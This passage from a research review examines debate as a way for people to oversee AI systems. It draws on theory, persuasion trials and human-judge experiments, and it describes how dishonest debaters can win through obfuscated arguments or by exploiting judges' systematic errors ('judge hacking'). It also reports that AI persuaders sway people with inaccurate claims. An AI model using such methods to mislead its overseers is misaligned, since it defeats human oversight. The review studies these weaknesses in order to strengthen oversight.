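4. They repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.
5. Each round carries its own reward. Alice gains by exposing bad estimates, and Bob gains by giving estimates that she can't show to be wrong.

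Suppose Alice's answer depends on 100 claims all being true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives each claim a probability of 99 per cent. These probabilities don't establish Alice's answer, because they are compatible with every such argument containing a false claim. Alice can't gain by challenging any single probability. As far as either debater can tell, each claim has a one in a hundred chance of being the false one, so 99 per cent is the right estimate.

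The general idea is computational indistinguishability, a notion from cryptography. Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from accurate ones with the computing power she has. She may try to hide the flaw again by splitting the claim she picked into another batch of obfuscated claims. In the simplified case that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to explain their proof, this leaves Bob's probability off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims in a batch, or 0.0001 for a batch of 100.

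The same freedom allows a dishonest Bob to damage an honest Alice. If all 100 of her claims are true, he can still assign each one a probability of 99 per cent. Alice knows that every figure is slightly too low, but disputing any one of them would win her only a tiny correction, and together the errors are enough to defeat her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to assume that an honest Alice has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change a little. An argument from 100 independent measurements would qualify if any 60 of them were enough to establish the conclusion, because lowering each from 100 per cent to 99 would leave the conclusion almost certain. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

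Nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments. The physics trials aren't encouraging, since even the honest arguments tended to be long chains in which one error could make the result wrong.

The protocol also lets Bob defeat an obfuscated argument without refuting any part of it, and the judge may never learn where the flaw was. To change their mind as well as their verdict, the judge has to trust the scoring of the probabilities, which is much more abstract than seeing that 15 is 3 × 5.

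### Judges with systematic errors

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a person answering a small question, and the guarantee holds only if that answer is right. Formal analyses of debate treat these human judgments as defining what is correct, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, so the judge can't be wrong under that definition.

A developer who wants to rely on debate has to defend that assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one possible defence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch's four main claims are that the AI has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that the AI will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.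 The judge matters most to the second claim, because an AI that is good at winning over a poor judge may not be honest.

The post *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what debate needs to reward the behaviour developers want. The list includes a solution to obfuscated arguments, a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, and "good human input".

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, takes up that last condition. He separates the debate from an ideal procedure, M, which decides what to ask people and how to combine their answers. Running all of M would be impractical, so the debaters argue about what it would conclude and people answer only a few of its questions. Even a perfect debate can do no better than M, so if M depends on a wrong human answer, perfect debaters will reproduce the mistake. Irving proposes looking for arguments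 that would still succeed if people were wrong on some small fraction ε of the questions. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Researchers can measure ε on questions whose answers they already know, but debate is meant for questions whose answers they don't know.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc model human mistakes more directly. In their model, a person questions a single AI and accepts its claim after enough successful checks. The chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever strategy the AI uses. This guarantee requires reliable bounds on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. But every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If an honest AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98 per cent of rounds, the model guarantees only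 a 67 per cent chance that a true claim survives 20 rounds.

Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones, because someone can ask the question again or ask another person. Systematic errors recur every time, and debaters can learn where they occur. Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting systematic errors instead of by being right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that judge hacking happens when developers train a model against an AI judge, and that adding a debate opponent reduces it.

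A low average error rate offers little protection against a debater who can search for the questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge is systematically wrong on 1 per cent of the small questions that might end a debate, and a lying debater can lay out the argument in 200 ways, each leading to a different final question. If the errors are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that the judge gets at least one of those 200 questions wrong. An honest opponent can make it harder to steer the debate to such a question, but can't win by exposing the lie if the judge will call the exposed statement true.

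According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries could reduce the risk. In the example above, if three judges vote and each is independently wrong on 1 per cent of the questions, the majority is wrong on only about 0.03 per cent. The debater's chance of finding a winning question among 200 then falls from 87 per cent to about 6 per cent. If all the judges are wrong on the same questions, the chance stays at 87 per cent however many judges there are.

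Voudouris and colleagues therefore predict that a majority vote will preserve an error that most of the jury shares. They also hold that a jury has to be robust on every claim a dishonest debater could steer towards, not just on average. They leave open how diverse the jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, whether juries should mix people and AI systems, and how to use the jurors' confidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident human judgments. This should help when people are unsure about what they get wrong, but it would make matters worse if they shared an error and were confident in it. Carro and colleagues have since tested several kinds of panel, with better results for people than for models.

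On some subjects it may be impossible to find jurors who don't share the error. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It mentions the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A jury of eminent physicists in 1880 would probably have believed in the aether unanimously.

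Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate can yet handle correlated evidence, where each part of a case is sound but the parts share a weakness. Suppose five studies support a conclusion and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03 per cent if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent if they all rely on the same dataset and fail together. A judge could assess every study correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. With no single false study to expose, the opponent would have to persuade the judge that the studies are less independent than they look.

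### Judges who learn only what the debaters reveal

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the judge a belief that changes by degrees, which H lacks. They propose rating a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. In their simplest model, called feature debate, the world consists of many separate facts, and the answer to the question depends on some or all of them. Each debater gives a numerical answer. The debaters then take turns revealing facts, which they can select but not falsify. The judge starts with a prior belief, revises it by the rules of probability after each fact, and favours the debater whose answer is closer to the resulting estimate.

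No debater in this game can refute a revealed fact, because every revealed fact is true. Whether the honest debater has an advantage depends on the question and the length of the debate. Suppose there are ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off. If the question is whether all ten are on, and one is off, an honest debater can settle it by revealing that switch. If the question is whether an even number are on, the judge still gives each answer a probability of exactly 50 per cent after seeing nine switches, so the honest debater has no advantage until the tenth is revealed.

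Weighing evidence falls between these two cases. Suppose 20 documents bear on a question, 12 supporting Alice and 8 supporting Bob, and each document doubles the odds in favour of the side it supports. A judge who began at even odds and read them all would end at 16 to 1 for Alice, or about 94 per cent. But if each debater can reveal only four, each will choose four that help their own side, and the judge will end at 50 per cent. The same happens if each can reveal eight. The judge begins to favour Alice only in the ninth round, when Bob runs out of helpful documents and can do no better than repeat himself.

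The judge in feature debate treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. This does little harm in the example, because the two debaters' selections cancel out. In consultancy, a judge who reasoned the same way would go from even odds to 16 to 1 after seeing four documents, even if the consultant was arguing for Bob's side and had left out all 12 of Alice's.

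## Experiments on belief after refutation, outside AI debate

The judge in a mathematical model either has no belief apart from the verdict or revises its belief exactly as the rules of probability require. People often revise their beliefs only partially after a refutation. Psychologists can measure the size of the revision because they control what each participant reads and can add one objection or one answer at a time. Studies of AI debate rarely isolate a refutation this way.

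### Belief after someone defeats the objection

A standard rule in computer science, from a framework that Dung published in 1995, is that a claim is acceptable if every objection to it has been defeated, whatever the arguments are about. Researchers call the claim's return to acceptability "reinstatement". In the holiday debate, the rule implies what one might expect anyway, that once Bob has answered Alice's passport objection, the judge will be as sure of Bali as before she raised it.

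Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people's confidence follows the rule. They illustrate the structure with three short arguments:

- Claim: Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill.
- Objection: Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone usage.
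- Answer: Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

Twenty people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai took part. Each rated the claim's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with the claim alone, then with the objection added, then with the answer to the objection added as well. They did this for six sets of arguments. Average confidence started at 5.9, fell to 4.0 after the objection and rose to 5.2 after the answer. The answer therefore restored a little under two thirds of the lost confidence.

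In a second experiment with 47 people, confidence again partly recovered. Some of them read two contradictory answers to an objection. For example, the objection might be that Cody is a bird and so can fly, and the two answers might be that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Both answers can't be right, but either would defeat the objection. Confidence recovered about as well as with a single answer, even among people who thought the two answers equally good. A judge may therefore be able to dismiss an objection without deciding which answer to it is correct.

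Rahwan and colleagues had thought confidence might end up higher than it began, since participants had seen a potential problem ruled out. They suggest that it ended lower because one objection prompts people to think of others. A judge who hadn't considered passports might start to wonder about visas. The drop may be reasonable. An unsuccessful attack should raise a judge's confidence if it was the best a capable opponent could find, but participants in Dubai had no reason to think the experimenters had chosen the strongest objection.

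A simpler explanation is that the answers weren't very good. Rahwan and colleagues asked another 18 people to rate the objections. Their average confidence in an objection's conclusion was 5.1 when it appeared alone and 4.1 when its answer appeared beside it. A rating of 4 meant "as false as true", so these readers still thought the conclusion was about as likely to be true as false. Some singers, for example, do have speech disorders. If the main participants felt the same way, it would have been unreasonable for their confidence in the original claim to return to 5.9. The experiment can't settle this, because different people rated the objections and the claims.

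Rahwan and colleagues conclude that an AI system arguing with people may do better to avoid a topic that could prompt an objection, even if it can answer the objection. A debater whose reward depends on the judge's belief would have the same reason not to mention a weakness in its case that it could answer, but its opponent can raise the weakness anyway.

### Beliefs that outlast a correction

A much larger body of research looks at false claims that people absorb before someone corrects them. In the usual design, which Johnson and Seifert helped to establish, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions flammable materials in a closet, and for one group a later report withdraws this. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a version in which the correction is that the closet was empty.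 Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

Many people still answer as though the closet had been full, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction typically reduces people's reliance on the false information, but often not to the level of people who never read it.

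One explanation was that people had drawn conclusions from the false report and couldn't find and undo them all afterwards. If so, a correction should work better when it comes immediately, before people can draw those conclusions. But in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that people made as many inferences from the misinformation after an immediate correction as after a later one. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), the effect occurs even when people remember the correction well. A detailed warning about the effect, given before they started reading, reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

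People seem more likely to keep using refuted information when rejecting it would leave events unexplained. In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert compared two ways of mentioning the same discredited information. Participants kept using it when it supplied a cause for the events, but not when the account mentioned it only in passing. Once readers learn that the closet was empty, they have no explanation for the fire. A debater who refutes the other side's explanation may therefore need to offer a better one. The experiments may overstate how much people still believe the discredited information, since someone asked what could have caused an explosion might name the only candidate they have heard of without thinking it likely.

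Estimates of the effect's size vary. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The influence that remained after correction averaged r = −0.05, where zero would mean that the corrections had removed all of it. This correlation accounts for only 0.25% of the variation between people and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). They also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent and fitted the audience's worldview.

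A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín, which they later corrected for coding errors, concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were "on average, not successful". The average effect was d = 0.11 (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined two different effects.

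Suppose people's belief in a false claim starts at 10 on a 100-point scale, rises to 50 when they read fake evidence, and falls to 30 after a correction. The correction lowered belief by 20 points, and 20 points of the misinformation's effect persist. The meta-analysis counted correction as positive and persistence as negative, so a study like this would average out to zero, even though the correction undid half of the misinformation's effect. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had done nothing.

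Simmons separated the two effects and found averages of 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, put the correction effect at 0.39. If belief ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means there is about a 61 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who read the correction would believe the false claim less than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

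Chan and Albarracín defend the pooled figure as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a misconception, a higher standard than reducing it. They also point out that only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects. The published results looked skewed in opposite directions, as if researchers studying correction had withheld failed corrections and those studying persistence had withheld cases where little persisted. Both averages may therefore be too large. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies differ too much to be combined. The persistence figures support his warning, since Walter and Tukachinsky's r of −0.05 is equivalent to a d of about −0.1, a quarter of the size Simmons calculated for science.

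Neither side in the dispute over averages thinks that corrections do nothing, or that they usually restore people to what they would have believed without the misinformation. Refuting a persuasive falsehood may well undo only part of the falsehood's effect on a judge.

Attitudes can also persist after the claims that produced them are corrected. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections countered the persuasive effect of positive misinformation, but negative misinformation continued to affect people's attitudes. The corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the negative misinformation had a stronger effect to begin with, so more of that effect remained. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change in response to the correction of misinformation* describes a similar pattern as typical, in which people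 who read misinformation and a correction do not return to the attitudes of people who read neither.

People may accept the corrected fact and keep the attitude anyway, but a difference between group averages doesn't establish this. The same averages could arise if some participants accepted the correction and changed their attitude completely, while others disbelieved the correction and kept theirs. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure belief in the fact and the attitude in the same people. Testing whether participants remember the correction isn't enough, since people can remember a statement they don't believe.

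These experiments also leave out most of what happens in a debate. The correction usually comes from the same narrator as the original report, and nobody defends the claim that the closet was full. A debate judge would hear the refutation from someone who wants to win, then hear the opponent dispute it. That could make the judge discount the refutation more, or trust it more if the opponent had no good reply.

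### When AI arguments do change minds

Given this research, recent trials of AI persuasion look surprising. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for resisting refutation. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 preprint in which Costello and colleagues found that language models can also effectively persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. So we can't conclude that an AI refuted an error just because it changed someone's mind.

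Other trials have used the method in politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. It also reports one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

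Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 participants. In the three experiments on attitudes, each participant first rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who argued for that position, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

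| Who argued for the position | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

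The debaters had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

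Among participants who initially disagreed with a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

Much of the AI's lead seems to have come from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

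At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a participant hears a new claim about every 23 seconds. Few people could check claims that quickly, and the participants evidently didn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

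Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given person. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility would be the most worrying for AI debate, because the list could still look long after an opponent had refuted several claims.

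These conversations are structured more like consultancy than debate, since only the participant could object. An opponent could have exposed the false claims, and equal word limits would have removed the AI's advantage in volume, but the trials didn't measure how much either would have helped. Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can score the changes in opinion as moves toward or away from the truth. The human persuaders could earn bonuses for persuading people, but the participants had no reward for reaching the right conclusion, unlike the judges in the debate study by Michael and colleagues. The AI systems followed a prompt to persuade and were not trained on the participants' ratings.

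In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. These results fit Hume's remark that sceptical arguments disturb people only briefly fairly well, although the participants had months to forget the conversations or hear other arguments. Some of the AI's effect remained, and the share that remained was at least as large as the human persuaders' share.

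In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

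### Project Debater and the audience's two votes

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater, an AI system for formal spoken debates, faced Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, in San Francisco. The system argued that governments should subsidise preschools. Both had fifteen minutes to prepare. Each then gave a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary.

The audience voted on the motion before and after, and the winner was the side that gained more votes. Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019), an account in a student newspaper, gives the figures:

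| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with subsidies (Project Debater's side) | 79% | 62% |
| Disagreed (Natarajan's side) | 13% | 30% |

Natarajan won, but when the organisers asked which side had better enriched the audience's knowledge of the topic, 58 per cent named Project Debater and 20 per cent named him. Noam Slonim, who co-led the project, says in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system scored significantly higher than its human opponents on this question in almost all their debates. Synced (2019) reports the same result from the system's June 2018 debate with the Israeli champion Noa Ovadia.

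The content of the debate suggests one reason the two votes could differ. Project Debater cited studies on how early education improves health and income and reduces crime. Natarajan argued that subsidies would mostly benefit middle-class families whose children probably already attended preschool, and that other programmes would do more about poverty. A listener could learn a lot from the studies, believe them all, and still decide that the money should go elsewhere, so Natarajan could change that listener's vote without refuting them.

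The change in votes is weaker evidence of Natarajan's skill than it looks, because he had 79 per cent of the audience to win over, while Project Debater could gain only from the 21 per cent who disagreed or were undecided. If each debater had converted about 26 per cent of the other side's supporters, and the undecided share had stayed at 8 per cent, Project Debater would have lost about 20 points and gained about 3. Its support would have fallen from 79 to 62 per cent, and Natarajan's would have risen from 13 to 30. The result is therefore as consistent with two equally persuasive debaters as with a clear human victory. It is also consistent with some voters changing their answers more or less at random. Only a record of how each person voted both times could show how many people moved in each direction.

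Slonim expected evidence to be less useful in an open conversation than on a debating stage, because a system that keeps "shooting evidence at the other side" will probably make the other person more defensive. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for text conversations between strangers. Their AI systems used this approach and were more persuasive than every group of humans tested. In the San Francisco debate, the machine also had the facts, but an opponent was there to argue that they didn't settle the question.

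A single live event can't separate the effect of that opponent from the effects of a synthetic voice, a skilled human speaker and an unusual audience, which Fortune (2019) describes as hundreds of journalists, industry insiders and software engineers at an IBM conference. But the event illustrates how much depends on which response a developer rewards. Training on the change in votes would have penalised Project Debater's performance. The knowledge ratings would have rewarded it, as would a simple majority vote at the end, when 62 per cent of the audience still agreed with its side.

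## Human judges' verdicts after AI debates

Unlike the San Francisco event, most studies of debate as a method of oversight use questions with known answers. Several use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People can usually answer the questions after reading a story carefully, but often not after only skimming it. A debater who has the story can therefore stand in for an AI system that knows more than its judge.

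### Short debates that did not help

The first results on these questions were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers. The answer they argued for was right about half the time. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could always look through the story, and in some tasks they also saw the quotations, in others both the quotations and the arguments.

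The judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding arguments did not clearly improve accuracy. On the half or so of the questions whose wrong answer had seemed most plausible to both hurried and careful readers, accuracy was 68 per cent with the story alone, 73 per cent with quotations, and 72 per cent with quotations and arguments.

The writers in this study hadn't seen each other's arguments, so the judges had no refutations to weigh. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked ten writers each to counter one of the earlier arguments. In a sample that the researchers checked, 90 per cent of the counter-arguments for the right answer, and 85 per cent of those for the wrong one, clearly responded to the opposing argument. These judges therefore saw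 each side challenged, though not necessarily refuted.

The 16 judges had been the most accurate in a pilot. They answered after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. For comparison, they also answered other questions twice using only the story and quotations.

| | Correct first time | Correct second time |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, then counter-arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
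| Quotations but no arguments | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Judges could also abstain, and in these rounds the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60 per cent sure. When Parrish and colleagues raised that threshold to 75 per cent, the share of correct answers rose after the counter-arguments, from 60.6 to 64.7 per cent. But it rose almost as much, from 63.3 to 66.7 per cent, when there were no arguments to read. A second look at the story would explain both increases.

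At the lower confidence threshold, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who didn't, although these differences weren't statistically significant either. At the higher threshold, judges who read arguments were no longer confidently wrong more often.

The arguments may have had so little effect partly because many judges didn't trust them. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey after the first study, 51 said they used the arguments. Another 21 said they ignored them, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading. The workers who ignored the arguments did about as well as those who used them, as one would expect from Fantl's example of the company doctor.

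Every ten extra words in an argument made the workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, though arguments for right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues suspected that the judges in these experiments had learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. In their own study, judges saw only short quotations from the story, which the debaters picked and the software marked as genuine. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. As in the protocol described earlier, judges could ask questions, gave a probability at each turn and chose when to stop.

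Judges picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time after debates between people (154 debates), compared with 74 per cent after consultancy with a person (96 consultancies). A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have reached only about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancy.

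Judges did better in debates than with consultants, even though they saw less evidence per round. Consultants revealed about 402 characters of new quotation each round, while the two debaters together revealed 362. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent can't refute it, so debaters need to quote less. A consultant, they think, has to back up everything. The opponent also chooses half the quotations in a debate. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge had to guess what the consultant was leaving out, and chose the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time.

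Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. It also debated poorly, and 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates was material it had already used, compared with 3 per cent for people.

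Judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely after debate than after consultancy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. At moderate confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies.

Judges in every condition were overconfident when they were most sure of their answers. When they ended a human debate at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time, even though the scoring rule heavily penalised confident errors.

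### Selecting arguments for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and again hid the story from the judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant could write up to 300. The software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly.

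They also selected the arguments for persuasiveness. For each turn, the debater or consultant wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, chose the one a judge seemed most likely to favour. The selection didn't use the correct answers and, unlike reinforcement learning, left the debating model unchanged.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and gave the best explanations. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

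| Who argued | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 arguments (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

The two studies used different judges and questions, so the selection of arguments may explain only part of the improvement over GPT-4. In the later study, some judges read a finished transcript and others could ask questions between rounds, but both groups were equally accurate in debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards what they are unsure about.

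The judges in this study were underconfident after debates, but their more confident judgements were more often correct. Discarding judgements on finished debates in which the judge was less than 75 per cent sure leaves 65 per cent of the questions, with 94 per cent accuracy. Combining several judgements of the same question, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88 to between 95 and 98 per cent. Most mistakes were therefore not shared by all the judges, which is when juries help. Khan and colleagues note that pooling may have evened out weak performances by the debaters as well as careless judging.

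To study persuasiveness itself, they ran a tournament among 20 debaters. These were four language models with different amounts of selection or revision of their arguments, and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, which turns the gap between two ratings into a predicted chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

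Debaters earned higher ratings when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, and the difference grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. With consultants, who argued without an opponent, the judge found it less often as persuasiveness rose, because selection improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones.

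There is less evidence on human judges. They were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 than when they were the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, even though Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60. By the rating formula, model judges would have favoured Claude about 69 per cent of the time. People apparently respond to different qualities in an argument than models do, so a method that makes debaters more persuasive to a model may not make them more persuasive to people. The weaker models also knew less and quoted less accurately, which could have lowered the judges' accuracy regardless of how persuasive the models were.

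The right answer may also have had an unfair advantage. Developers had trained all these models to be helpful and honest, and the models often conceded when Khan and colleagues assigned them a wrong answer. The researchers reduced these concessions with better prompts and plausible wrong answers, but a model without such training might argue for falsehoods much more effectively.

Both studies found that people do better with a debate than with one unreliable adviser. Neither tested whether people do better with a debate than with the debaters' quotations alone, so the studies don't resolve the doubt raised by the earlier experiments, in which arguments added nothing in a similar comparison. Khan and colleagues did test this with model judges, which were more accurate with the quotations alone. Of the 16 human judges in their study who answered a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on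 the quotations.

### Why judges sided against the truth

Both teams labelled what went wrong in each debate that their judges had misjudged, and a debate could have several labels. Khan and colleagues classified 161 mistaken judgements, about 57 of them in debates. Michael and colleagues had about 24 misjudged debates.

| What went wrong in the debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
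|---|---|---|
| The debater with the right answer used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| The judge missed or misread something clear | 38% | 25% |
| The judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| The debater with the right answer didn't properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Rhetoric or style won the judge over | 8% | Not a category |

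The most common cause of wrong verdicts was that the honest debater argued badly. Khan and colleagues found that the story often contained a quotation that clearly supported the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said, but the honest debater didn't use it. Some debaters repeated earlier quotations instead. A judge who sides with the opponent in such a debate may be reasoning well from the poor evidence presented, like the judge of the holiday debate who chooses Alaska because Bob never mentions expedited passports.

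The most common problem in consultancy was that the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 52 per cent of the mistakes in the earlier study and 74 per cent in the later one. When the judge asked for evidence against the consultant's answer, the consultant would offer something harmless, and the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding anything.

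Some errors look easy to prevent. In the study by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after a single round, and another 8 per cent ended as soon as the judge switched to the other answer. In both cases, requiring one more round would at least have let the opposing debater reply to the argument that had convinced the judge.

The shares for rhetoric and false intuition are less reliable because the researchers worked from transcripts and judges' explanations, and judges may not have known when a speech convinced them partly because it was fluent. The large difference between the two studies on false intuitions may reflect who did the labelling as much as how people judged.

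Hindsight also makes it easier to fault the honest debater. Someone who has the story and knows the answer can find the quotation the honest debater should have used. Michael and colleagues point out that spotting the dishonest debater's missed opportunities is much harder, because it requires inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it. More skilled debaters would presumably make fewer mistakes when arguing for the truth, but they would also be better at lying.

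These failures determine how much a judge should infer when a debater doesn't refute an argument. In the original proposal, the judge can treat a debater's inability to refute an argument as reliable proof of it. Michael and colleagues remark that, in the worst case, judges may have to decide only when one side has given positive proof of its answer, which makes debate less powerful. The absence of a refutation could count as proof only as debaters improve and judges learn how good they are.

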